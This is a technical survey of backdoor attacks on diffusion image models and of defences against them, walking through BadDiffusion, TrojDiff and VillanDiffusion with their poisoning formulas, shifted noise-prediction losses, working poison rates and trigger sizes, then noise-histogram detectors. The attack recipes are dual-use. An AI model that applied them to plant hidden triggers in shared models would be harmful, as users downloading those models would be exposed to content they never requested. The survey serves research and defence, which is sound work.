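# Backdoors in diffusion models: visible triggers, traces in the weights, and detection in third-party models

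## Diffusion models, backdoors and downloaded models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into such a model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but produces an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern or word. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) added a backdoor to a model released by Google, which generates faces like those in the CelebA-HQ photo collection, by training it further. The altered model still generates faces from plain noise, but when someone adds a picture of eyeglasses to the noise, it always generates the same image of a cat, whatever the rest of the noise looks like.

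The cat stands in for an image that nobody would want a product to display. Someone who downloaded this model and generated a few thousand faces with it would see nothing wrong. The practical problem is how someone who did not train a model can find out whether it contains a backdoor.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They scale pixel values to the range −1 to 1 and then define a forward process, which spoils a training image x_0 over T steps by mixing in Gaussian noise of variance β_t at step t. Nobody has to run these steps one by one, because a formula gives the spoiled image at any step directly:

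x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here ε is an array of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s up to t. As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_t is nearly all image at the start and nearly all noise at the end. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values √ᾱ_T is about 0.006, so less than one per cent of the image's amplitude remains at the final step.

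A neural network, written ε_θ, receives x_t and t and has to estimate the noise that went in. Training picks a random image, a random step and fresh noise, and adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The output ε_θ(x_t, t) is a prediction of the noise ε. Substituting it and x_t into the first formula and solving for x_0 also gives an estimate of the clean image.

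Generation runs the other way. It begins with the starting noise x_T, a random array from the standard normal distribution, and computes for each t from T down to 1

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

where α_t = 1−β_t, z is fresh noise (zero at the last step) and σ_t is a fixed constant. Each step takes away a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the array and puts a little randomness back. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, also describe a faster variant, DDIM, which can skip steps and add no fresh noise. The starting noise then fixes the image completely.

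This procedure makes a backdoor possible. The training loss constrains the network only on arrays that the forward process produces. Noise containing an image of eyeglasses is not one of them, so an attacker can train the network to respond differently to it with little effect on the ordinary response. Each step also starts from the result of the previous one, so a small, steady bias in the noise prediction can add up to a completely different picture.

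### Text-to-image models and LoRA adapters

The face generator takes no instructions, but the diffusion models most people use do. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) records successful backdoors in both kinds. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) describe the design behind Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image model that many backdoor experiments use. They wanted to reduce computation, because the strongest models working on raw pixels took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train and about five days on one GPU to produce 50,000 images. So they added an autoencoder, a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a much smaller array, called the latent, and the other turns a latent back into pixels. The diffusion process works on latents, so the starting noise is the size of a latent.

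A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The denoising network, usually a U-Net, which shrinks the array and expands it again, takes in these vectors through layers of cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The queries Q come from the image in progress, and the keys K and values V come from the text vectors. Each is computed with its own learned weight matrix, and d is the dimension of a query. For every location in the image, the softmax gives each token a weight. These weights sum to one, and the layer's output at that location is the weighted average of the token values. The weights of a single token across all locations form an attention map. In *CoCoNO* (2024), a paper on choosing better starting noise, the maps for "cow" and "buffalo" have high weights where each animal stands.

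An attacker can tamper with any of these parts, and a backdoor may be in the text encoder alone. Developers sometimes freeze this encoder and sometimes train it together with the denoising network (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Newer models have more to inspect. SDXL, the successor to Stable Diffusion, has a second text encoder and a U-Net three times as large (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023).

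Few users train a whole model. They take a published one, the base model, and specialise it, often by a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. It leaves a weight matrix W_0 of the base model as it is and learns an addition to it:

W = W_0 + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W_0 is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. (This d is not the d in the attention formula.) For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix and a rank of 8, the two factors hold 20,480 numbers instead of 1.6 million. Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the file for a specialised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The file that holds the factors is a LoRA adapter. A user can swap one adapter for another, or add BA permanently to the base weights, which leaves no separate file that might draw attention. A product of rank r can change a layer's output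 in at most r independent directions, which is one reason inspectors examine the weight difference ΔW.

The public sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face host many ready-made adapters, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) names both as sources. *TokenScanner* (2026) proposes a backdoor detector for adapters and uses 840 popular ones to measure false alarms.

### What counts as a backdoor

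The trigger is the pattern or words that switch the backdoor on. The target is the image or content that the attacker wants in response. Attackers often link the two by adding examples that contain both to the training data, and the poison rate is the share of the training data made up of such examples. Truong and colleagues give the commercial example of a model that makes Starbucks imagery whenever the prompt contains "coffee".

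*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguishes five types of backdoor target: a fixed image, a patch added to an otherwise normal image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. A fixed image is conspicuous once it appears, but a replaced object could pass for an ordinary mistake, as when the prompt asks for a dog and the model draws a cat but gets everything else right.

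Diffusion models make mistakes such as drawing hands with six fingers, skipping words of the prompt and sometimes producing offensive pictures that nobody requested. These failures come from the training data and the limits of the method, and users encounter them in normal use. A backdoor is something a person inserts deliberately, and it responds consistently to a condition that other people are unlikely to meet. It also differs from an adversarial attack, in which the attacker crafts an input to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with, so the weights contain no trace of the attack.

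A special trigger word alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. People who teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, routinely tie it to a rare token like "sks" or "tok". *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to recognise adapters made for child sexual abuse imagery, found a rare trigger word in 12.4 per cent of the adapters it counted. Only 22 adapters, or 0.2 per cent, combined a rare trigger word with regularisation, which is extra training on ordinary images that preserves normal behaviour when the word is absent.

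*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes adapters trained in pairs, on the same images of one person and with the same settings. One adapter in each pair had a readable trigger that revealed who the person was, and the other had an opaque string of letters and digits. Both triggers work the same way, but users can tell what will appear only from the readable one. To judge whether users could know what a trigger does, an inspector would presumably need to read what the publisher wrote as well as examine the weights.

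Normal quality checks miss backdoors because the tester inspects and scores images generated from random noise or everyday prompts, and none of those inputs contains the trigger. A visual trigger will not appear in random noise by chance. For example, a pattern that shifts a thousand values of the starting noise by 0.5 each moves the noise about 16 standard deviations along the direction of that pattern. Planting a backdoor also doesn't have to make ordinary images worse. In the eyeglasses experiment, a model with a poison rate of 50 per cent scored about 10 per cent better on image quality than Google's original.

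### Who attacks and who checks

In this literature, the attacker controls training or fine-tuning. Chou and colleagues allow the attacker to change the data, the loss function and the training settings, and to start from a clean public model, which saves most of the expense. The attacker then publishes the model with a description of what it does. The user downloads it, measures the quality of its images and accepts it if the score is about as good as described. As evidence that people rely on strangers' models, Chou and colleagues cite Waifu Diffusion, a third party's fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. They do not accuse it of containing a backdoor, but argue that a clean base model does not guarantee that models fine-tuned from it are clean.

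The US standards institute NIST includes supply-chain attacks in its taxonomy of threats to generative AI, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. Documentation so far gives users little help. In the study of abuse-imagery adapters, only 21 per cent of the files came with a detailed training record, which the publisher's own software writes.

Many people never have a copy of the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain in which an attacker uploads a model and a company downloads it in good faith, fine-tunes it on private data and sells access to it as a service. An auditor, perhaps a government agency or a platform that resells many models, then has to judge the model without seeing its weights, which the company keeps secret.

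What a defender can do depends on access, which comes at three levels:

- **Weights** (white-box). The defender has the file, can run and alter the model at will and, with the base model also at hand, can compute the weight difference.
- **Intermediate signals** (grey-box). The defender sees quantities that arise during generation, above all the noise prediction at each step, but no weights. Wang and colleagues imagine a contract under which the company hands over these logs, together with 500 clean samples for comparison.
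- **Outputs only** (black-box). The defender sends in requests and looks at the images.

Truong and colleagues define the same levels for attackers. For defenders, the middle level is the most delicate because it depends on the company's honesty. Relying on that honesty is reasonable when the company is itself a victim, as Wang and colleagues assume, but a company with something to hide could falsify the logs.

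Defenders also ask two different questions. Input-level detection decides whether one particular request contains a trigger, so it can run as a filter in front of a working service, and when an attack comes the trigger is there to examine. Model-level detection decides whether the model contains a backdoor at all, usually before anyone has seen the trigger. The comparison in *TokenScanner* shows how much this matters. No existing method did its task of examining an adapter without the trigger, so the rival methods, which judge prompts, received prompts with the true trigger already in them. (Lin and colleagues use "model-level" for defences that remove a backdoor, a different job.)

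### How to measure an attack and a detector

The usual score for image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and collects the values in its last pooling layer. With m and C for the mean and covariance of these values over the generated images, and m_w and C_w for the real ones,

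FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^{1/2})

A lower score is better, and zero means that the two sets of images have the same mean and covariance. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each measurement, while Chou and colleagues generated 10,000. Scores from samples of different sizes are not strictly comparable.

For a fixed target image, the mean squared error (MSE) measures how closely the triggered output matches the target. It is the squared difference between the two images, averaged over all pixel values. Across the five fixed-image attacks that Lin and colleagues compared, the MSE ranged from 0.001 to 0.095. It is useless when the target is "a cat instead of a dog", because many different pictures would qualify.

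Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. It can vary considerably depending on what is used to judge the images. When Lin and colleagues tested EvilEdit, an attack that edits weights directly, on turning dogs into cats, its success rate was 37.1 per cent when judged by an image classifier and 61.1 per cent when judged by the multimodal model GPT-4o. An attack can also have a high success rate but lose most of the rest of the prompt. One version of the RickRolling attack, which alters the text encoder, reached 96.8 per cent when judged by GPT-4o but kept only 5.5 per cent of the other things the prompt had asked for, compared with 85.3 per cent for EvilEdit.

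Detectors generally produce a score, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random backdoored case scores above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers can calculate the AUROC without choosing a threshold, but a user has to choose one, and the proportion of alarms that are false then depends on how rare backdoors are. If one adapter in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that catches 95 per cent of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones will raise about fifty false alarms for each backdoor it finds.

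## Planting a backdoor with a visible pattern in the starting noise

The eyeglasses that turn every face into a cat are one case of a method that Chou and colleagues named BadDiffusion. The attacker changes only the training, not the network's architecture or the sampler, which is the procedure that turns starting noise into an image. On a chosen share of the training examples, the network receives different arrays and has to give different noise predictions.

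To plant this backdoor, an attacker has to change the training program as well as the data. The backdoor has to tie a target image, such as a cat, to a particular kind of starting noise, which the training program adds to the images. If the attacker only added a thousand cats to a collection of faces, the model would occasionally draw a cat from ordinary noise.

### A second forward process

For the poisoned examples, BadDiffusion replaces the ordinary forward process with one that leads from the target to noise that contains the trigger:

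x'_t = √ᾱ_t y + (1−√ᾱ_t) r + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here y is the target and r is an image that contains the trigger. Early in the process √ᾱ_t is almost 1, so x'_t is the target with a little noise added. At the last step √ᾱ_t is about 0.006, so x'_t is almost exactly r plus full-strength noise. The poisoned process therefore ends in noise with a mean of r, rather than the mean of zero in the ordinary process. A network trained on both processes learns to turn plain noise into photographs and noise containing the trigger into the target.

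If a pixel is 0.8 in the target and 0.5 in the trigger image, then at a step where ᾱ_t is 0.25, and √ᾱ_t is therefore 0.5, its mean value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. In ordinary training, a clean pixel of 0.8 has a mean of 0.40 at this step. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 in both cases, so one pixel is weak evidence of which process produced it. The network can distinguish the two processes because the trigger shifts hundreds of pixels together.

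The image r is more than the bare pattern. For each poisoned example, the program takes a clean training image x and pastes the pattern g onto it:

r = M ⊙ g + (1−M) ⊙ x

The mask M is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Each poisoned example has the same pattern over a different photograph. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker adds the pattern to the starting noise without a photograph.

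Training with real backgrounds also lets the backdoor work when the model repairs pictures. Chou and colleagues damaged CIFAR10 images by adding noise or cutting out lines and boxes, then used a backdoored model to restore them. The model restored images without the trigger, but produced the target when the damaged image contained the trigger. A user can therefore introduce the trigger by uploading a picture for repair.

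### The shifted noise prediction

The network still has to predict ε on clean examples. If the attacker also trained it to predict ε on poisoned examples, the trigger would stay in the array during generation, because the sampler subtracts only the predicted noise. The attacker therefore needs a noise prediction that makes an unmodified sampler remove the trigger too.

The right prediction follows from a change of variable. Subtract the trigger image and call the result u_t = x'_t − r. Then

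u_t = √ᾱ_t (y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

This is the ordinary forward process, with y − r in place of the clean image. The ordinary generation step is therefore correct for u:

u_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (u_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) ε) + σ_t z

Putting x' − r back in place of u on both sides and collecting the terms in r gives

x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x'_t − (1−√α_t) r − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) ε) + σ_t z

The user's software has no term for r. It computes the ordinary step, in which the only thing it subtracts from x'_t is β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t) times the noise prediction. The two expressions agree only if the noise prediction includes the missing term. Since β_t = 1−α_t = (1−√α_t)(1+√α_t), the condition simplifies to

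ε_θ(x'_t, t) = ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)] r

On poisoned examples, the BadDiffusion loss is the squared distance between the network's output and this expression. On clean examples it is the ordinary loss. (One line of the paper prints the coefficient of r in x'_t as √(1−ᾱ_t), but the forward process and the derivation in the appendix use 1−√ᾱ_t.)

With the usual 1,000-step schedule, √α_t never falls below 0.99, so the coefficient of r is close to half of √(1−ᾱ_t). It is about 0.005 at the first timestep, 0.43 at the step in the one-pixel example, and 0.50 near the last timestep, where generation begins. In the one-pixel example, the network has to predict the true noise plus 0.22. At the beginning of generation, its output contains the trigger image at about half strength, added to the noise. Several methods for reconstructing an unknown trigger use this kind of shift.

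The sampler then gradually removes the trigger until only the target is left. Each step subtracts (1−√α_t) r, which is about 1 per cent of the trigger image at timestep 1,000 and 0.005 per cent at timestep 1. Together with the rescaling, this reduces the share of r in the array from 1−√ᾱ_t to 1−√ᾱ_{t−1}, while the share of the target rises from √ᾱ_t to √ᾱ_{t−1}.

### How much poisoning it takes

Most of the BadDiffusion experiments use CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The triggers were a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 by 14 pixels, or 19 per cent of the image. The five targets were the trigger pattern in the same place, the pattern moved up and to the left, a box in the corner, a shoe and a hat. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Google's public CIFAR10 model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged three runs. Besides the MSE, they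 measured structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 when two images are identical. The ranges below cover all five targets, and those for MSE and SSIM also cover both triggers.

| Poison rate | MSE to target | SSIM to target | FID, stop sign | FID, grey box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Google's model) | 0.106–0.338 | below 0.001 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.051–0.166 | 0.27–0.65 | 8.1–8.8 | 8.2–9.9 |
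| 10% | 0.003–0.009 | 0.92–0.99 | 7.4–7.8 | 8.4–11.0 |
| 20% | below 0.001 | 0.99–1.00 | 7.7–8.4 | 8.1–12.9 |
| 50% | below 0.0001 | 1.00 | 7.7–8.1 | 8.4–20.1 |
| 90% | below 0.0001 | 1.00 | 7.2–8.0 | 12.3–55.4 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a poison rate of 5 per cent is enough in most of these settings, which is a generous reading of the results. At that rate the MSE had fallen by between a third and 70 per cent, so the trigger had a strong effect but did not reliably produce a clean copy of the target. Reliable copies required a poison rate of 10 to 20 per cent, or 5,000 to 10,000 poisoned images.

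Longer training can make up for a low poison rate. When Chou and colleagues trained the network from scratch for 400 epochs, with 5 per cent poisoning and the grey box as trigger, it reproduced the hat almost perfectly, with an MSE of 0.000003. But ordinary images were worse than after fine-tuning, with an FID of 18.0 instead of 8.5. The attack's success seems to depend on how often the network is trained on poisoned examples in total, which the attacker can increase by raising the poison rate or training for longer.

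With half the data poisoned, 10 epochs of fine-tuning were enough for the grey box to produce the hat at an SSIM of 0.996. With 20 per cent poisoned, the SSIM was 0.61 after 10 epochs and 0.97 after 20. However, the model trained on half-poisoned data had an FID of 18.9 after 10 epochs, worse than Google's original, so a user who compared scores might have rejected it. Its FID improved to 10.8 only by epoch 50.

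The face model, which generates images of 256 by 256 pixels, needed more poisoning. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned it for 100 epochs. At a poison rate of 20 per cent, the eyeglasses trigger produced the target image of the cat with an MSE of 0.003, compared with 0.385 for the untouched model, and the FID improved from 8.43 to 7.43. A grey box trigger did not reliably produce the hat at 20 per cent, where the MSE was 0.066, but it did at 30 per cent.

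Planting the backdoor improved ordinary images, probably because the attacker also trains the model further on clean images, and the public CIFAR10 model had room to improve. Chou and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the same model on clean data only. They report an FID of 28.59 for it and call this better than the original's 14.83. Lower FID is better, so the number must be a misprint, and the comparison can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

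The choice of trigger affects image quality at high poison rates. With the stop sign, the FID stayed near 8 even when 90 per cent of the data carried the trigger. With the grey box, the FID stayed below the original model's up to a poison rate of 30 per cent, but reached 55 for one target at 90 per cent. Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training more likely to collapse. An attacker has little reason to poison so much of the data, since 20 per cent already gives near-perfect copies of the target.

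### Whole classes of images as the target

BadDiffusion's targets are single fixed images. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, published at the same conference, wanted a trigger that could also call up a varied set of images, and they built the poisoned process differently:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) (μ + γε), with μ = (1−γ) δ

The trigger image is δ, x_0 is an image from the attacker's chosen set, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. BadDiffusion adds the trigger to full-strength noise, whereas TrojDiff weakens the noise as it mixes in the trigger, which keeps the values in roughly the usual range. The main experiments used a γ of 0.6, so the triggered starting noise was 40 per cent a picture of Hello Kitty and 60 per cent noise. In the one-pixel example, this gives the pixel a mean of 0.57 instead of 0.65 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.52 instead of 0.87.

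For a patch trigger, γ is 1 outside the patch, which leaves the noise there normal, and 0.1 inside it, which produces a nearly white square in the bottom right corner. Chen and colleagues also tried a purely white square, with γ at zero. This made little difference when the target class was in the original training data. When it was not, the share of generated images in that class fell from 75 to 40 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the standard sampler, and a grey patch remained in the corner. The model could not turn those pixels into varied content because they had no randomness.

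Unlike BadDiffusion, TrojDiff trains the network to predict plain ε on poisoned examples, without shifting it by the trigger. A modified sampler then removes μ and scales the noise by γ. This makes the attack weaker when the victim downloads the model. A BadDiffusion model produces its target in standard software when the starting noise contains the trigger, but TrojDiff also needs the modified sampler, so the attacker must control the generation software or run the model personally.

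Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of target:

- **A class the model already knows.** The trigger makes a CIFAR-10 model generate only horses, or a face model generate only smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth.
- **A class from elsewhere.** The trigger makes the same models write the digit 8 in many different hands.
- **One fixed image**, in this case Mickey Mouse.

They fine-tuned for 100,000 steps and used an image classifier to judge the first two kinds of target. With the Hello Kitty trigger and the standard sampler's 1,000 steps, the classifier counted 90.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 outputs as horses. It recognised 90.0 per cent of real horse photographs, so the attack could hardly have scored higher on this test. With the white patch, 79.3 per cent of outputs counted as horses. The handwritten digit appeared in more than 99 per cent of cases with either trigger,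 and the copies of Mickey Mouse were nearly exact. The first kind of target is the most worrying of the three because a horse among other animals is much less likely to make a user suspicious than a cartoon mouse.

These experiments include a control that BadDiffusion lacks, a model fine-tuned on clean data alone. On CIFAR-10, the original model had an FID of 3.18 and the control 4.60, so fine-tuning here made the model slightly worse rather than better. The backdoored versions scored between 4.59 and 4.81, which means the backdoor raised FID by at most about 0.2 points. On the face collection, the control scored 5.88 and the backdoored models between 5.43 and 5.98.

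The backdoor formed rather suddenly during training. In a test with the horse target, the attack success rate rose from zero after 20,000 steps to 85.9 per cent after 50,000. The quality of ordinary images hardly changed throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed when the backdoor formed.

### Other samplers and other models

BadDiffusion's backdoor almost stopped working when tested with two faster samplers that add no fresh noise, a kind many users prefer. The main results all use the original sampler, which at a poison rate of 10 per cent gave an MSE of 0.009 for the stop sign that should reproduce itself. When Chou and colleagues switched to DDIM with 50 steps, the MSE rose to 0.128, close to the 0.148 of an untouched model. DPM-Solver gave 0.130 with 20 steps.

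The same team explained the failure in a follow-up paper. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, traced it to the amount of predicted noise that a sampler subtracts. The original sampler subtracts more than it needs to for a clean image and then puts some randomness back. A deterministic sampler puts nothing back, so over the same stretch of timesteps it subtracts only about half as much. A trigger term of half r in the noise prediction is then too small to remove the trigger. It has to be twice as large:

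ε + [2√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)] r

Near the last timestep, the network now has to output the noise plus the whole trigger image. In Chou and colleagues' formula, the trigger term contains the factor 2/(1+ζ), where ζ is 1 for samplers that add fresh noise and 0 for deterministic ones. BadDiffusion is the case ζ = 1.

The correction reduced the MSE with DDIM from 0.128 to 0.025 for the same stop sign at the same poison rate. At a poison rate of 20 per cent, the MSE was 0.0007. With DPM-Solver, it was 0.009 at 10 per cent. The corrected models were fine-tuned for 100 epochs instead of 50, which may explain part of the improvement. As Chou and colleagues reduced the randomness of DDIM, the error of BadDiffusion rose and the error of the version with the doubled term fell.

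A single choice of ζ does not suit deterministic and stochastic samplers equally well, so the attacker has to guess which kind the victim will use. A backdoor made for deterministic samplers works with many of them, including DDIM, DPM-Solver, UniPC and PNDM, without modifying them. But someone who tests a suspicious model with only one sampler could still miss a backdoor that works with another.

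VillanDiffusion also covers other noise schedules. Its poisoned forward process is

x'_t = α̂(t) y + ρ̂(t) r + β̂(t) ε

The functions α̂, ρ̂ and β̂ set how much of the target, the trigger image and the noise the array contains at time t. Setting them to √ᾱ_t, 1−√ᾱ_t and √(1−ᾱ_t), respectively, gives BadDiffusion. In score-based models, an older family of diffusion models, α̂ is constant because the image keeps its full strength while the noise grows until it hides the image. The attacker computes the matching trigger term for the noise prediction numerically.

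The results are weaker outside CIFAR10, although the formula is general. On the face model, a poison rate of 20 per cent was enough, but the FID rose by 25 to 85 per cent after 1,500 epochs. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to bring it down. A latent diffusion model for faces needed a poison rate of 70 per cent for the stop sign to produce the hat. For a score-based model, they added triggers without photographs behind them, equal in number to 70 per cent of the training set, and reached an attack success rate of 70 per cent while the FID rose by 12.7 per cent. These attacks are feasible for someone who controls the whole training process, but they need far more poisoned data than the few per cent that the CIFAR10 results suggested.

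For models that take a prompt, the method allows a visual trigger or a trigger in the caption. The visual trigger works as before, except that the network also receives the text vectors. For a caption trigger, the attacker pairs the target with captions that contain the trigger word and trains with the ordinary loss. This loss doesn't shift the noise prediction, because the starting noise contains no pattern for the sampler to remove.

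Chou and colleagues planted such caption triggers in Stable Diffusion v1-4 with a rank-4 LoRA adapter, without changing the text encoder. The invented word "mignneko" worked well on both captioned image datasets they tried. Triggers that barely changed the text encoder's output worked badly because the model could not distinguish triggered captions from clean ones and produced the target for both.

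### Why the early triggers were large

Triggers such as a stop sign that covers a fifth of the image, or a cartoon cat blended over all of it, are easy to see. This is partly because Chen and colleagues adopted two designs from earlier backdoors in image classifiers, patches and blended pictures. Stealth also had little value in the situation these papers describe, where nobody inspects the starting noise.

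The main advantage of a strong pattern is that the network can recognise it reliably. Suppose a pattern shifts each value it covers by 0.5. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels contains 588 values across the three colour channels, so it moves the starting noise by about 12 standard deviations along the pattern's direction. An ideal detector with its threshold halfway would mistake plain noise for triggered noise less than once in a billion draws. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 values and moves the noise by only 3.5 standard deviations. The same detector would then be wrong about 4 per cent of the time.

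If the network cannot distinguish poisoned inputs from clean ones, squared error pushes it towards a weighted average of the two noise predictions, which is wrong for both. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1, so the average is close to the ordinary prediction and the backdoor fails. A larger or stronger pattern makes the inputs easier to distinguish, so the attacker can use fewer poisoned examples and do less harm to ordinary images.

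Larger triggers mostly worked better when Chou and colleagues varied the size. They apparently used a poison rate of 5 per cent, since the results for the standard size match those in the table above. With a grey box of 18 by 18 pixels, the model reproduced the five targets with an SSIM between 0.89 and 0.94. The range was 0.31 to 0.62 at the standard 14 by 14, and 0.03 to 0.41 at 4 by 4. The stop sign worked better at 8 by 8 than at 14 by 14 for four of the five targets, perhaps because its sharp colours and edges matter more than its area, but the 4 by 4 version was the weakest for every target.

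A trigger can also be too strong. When Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.3 for their blended trigger, the starting noise was mostly Hello Kitty, and traces of the trigger remained in the finished images. The attack success rate was highest at 0.6, where the trigger was still plainly visible in the starting noise. At 0.9, where Hello Kitty makes up only a tenth of the mixture, the rate fell to 83.4 per cent with the original sampler and 79.1 per cent with DDIM, and some outputs were not horses.

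An attacker also has to get the visible trigger into the model. The software normally draws the starting noise at random, without input from the user, so the attacker must run the model personally, supply the noise to a service that accepts it, or hide the pattern in a picture that someone asks the model to repair. This limits the harm that noise triggers can do to an ordinary user of a text-to-image service. Such triggers suit an attacker who wants to show that a model can produce something damaging on demand, or an owner who wants to prove where a copied model came from. Chou and colleagues mention the second use, with the trigger as a watermark query.

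Defenders still test against all three attacks, which date from 2022 and 2023, although research on backdoors has since moved on to prompts and adapters. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion as the state of the art. It expresses their poisoned processes as one formula with three sets of coefficients, and gives a small white box as its example of a trigger. Lin and colleagues likewise build their 2025 benchmark on a single formulation of the attacks. A shared formula makes it easier to compare defences, but it also favours detectors that look for a large, fixed shift in the noise. A high score against these triggers is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who hides the pattern.

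## Testing the starting noise for a visible trigger

Someone who runs a diffusion model can check the starting noise before the model receives it. A visible trigger changes the noise's statistics, and this is unusually easy to check because the defender knows the exact distribution of clean noise. For any model and any kind of image, each value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

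The simplest test is to add up all the values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and for clean noise their sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √3,072, or about 55. A trigger that adds 0.5 to every value in a box of 14 by 14 pixels changes 588 values, so it raises the sum by 294, or 5.3 standard deviations. A defender who rejects every array whose sum is more than 3 standard deviations from zero will catch about 99 per cent of arrays with this trigger and reject about one clean array in 370.

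The network can recognise the box more reliably than this because it learns the position in training and can ignore the other 2,484 values. A defender who has never seen the pattern doesn't know which values to ignore. With a box of 4 by 4 pixels, the total rises by only 24, less than half a standard deviation, so the simple test is nearly useless. But triggers this small also worked badly in the BadDiffusion experiments.

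The sum is a crude measure, since the bright and dark parts of a pattern can cancel out. The blended trigger of Chen and colleagues, which is 40 per cent Hello Kitty and 60 per cent noise, shows up better in the squares of the values, because blending weakens the noise as well as shifting its mean. In clean noise the average square is 1. In the blend, the noise contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and the picture at most 0.4² = 0.16, if its pixels lie between −1 and 1. The average square is therefore at most about 0.52, which over 3,072 values is a shortfall of at least about 19 standard deviations.

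### Comparing the whole distribution

A histogram registers both kinds of change. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *DisDet*, built their detector on one. It works as follows:

1. Sort all the values of an array into 50 bins and calculate the share that falls into each.
2. Do the same for an array of clean noise, which serves as the reference.
3. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.
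4. Reject the array if the result reaches a threshold.

If p_i is the share of the array's values in bin i and q_i the share in the reference, the score is

D = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Identical histograms give a score of zero. With natural logarithms, a bin that contains 6 per cent of the array's values but 4 per cent of the reference's adds 0.06 × log 1.5, or about 0.024. Bins that contain a smaller share of the array's values than of the reference's lower the score, but the total never falls below zero.

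Two arrays of clean noise also differ a little by chance, so the threshold has to allow for that. Sui and colleagues score many clean arrays against the reference and set the threshold at the average score plus three standard deviations. They can do this without triggered examples or access to the model.

They tested the method on models for CIFAR-10 and for CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with the Hello Kitty blend from TrojDiff and the eyeglasses from BadDiffusion. The average scores were:

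| Images | Clean noise | Threshold | Hello Kitty | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.269 |
| CelebA | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.165 | 0.260 |

The threshold for faces is lower because each array has four times as many values, which makes its histogram smoother. In all these settings, the detector caught all the triggered noise and let through at least 99.8 per cent of the clean noise. The gap between the average score and the threshold was smallest in absolute terms for Hello Kitty on CIFAR-10, but even there it was almost ten times the scores' standard deviation. The TrojDiff attacks succeeded in 87 to 100 per cent of cases without the detector, depending on the target and the sampler, and in none with it, because the rejected noise never reached the model. Checking one CIFAR-10 array took 1.4 milliseconds.

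The detector caught fewer of the arrays containing TrojDiff's other trigger, the nearly white patch in a corner. It caught 90.4 per cent, and the attack succeeded in the remaining 9.6 per cent. It probably missed these because a histogram discards position. A person looking at the array would notice a white square, but in the histogram the square only adds a few values to one bin, and clean noise also contains some values of that size.

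SpecDet, a follow-up method described in *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026), keeps the information about position. It looks for small local irregularities using a Fourier transform, which breaks an array down into waves of different widths. In clean noise every width has the same strength on average, while a solid patch adds strength mostly to the wide waves. The defender can repair the model only after someone has used the trigger, because the first step is to reconstruct the trigger by comparing the rejected arrays with clean ones. The defender then removes the backdoor by training the model further on clean images with the reconstructed trigger laid over them.

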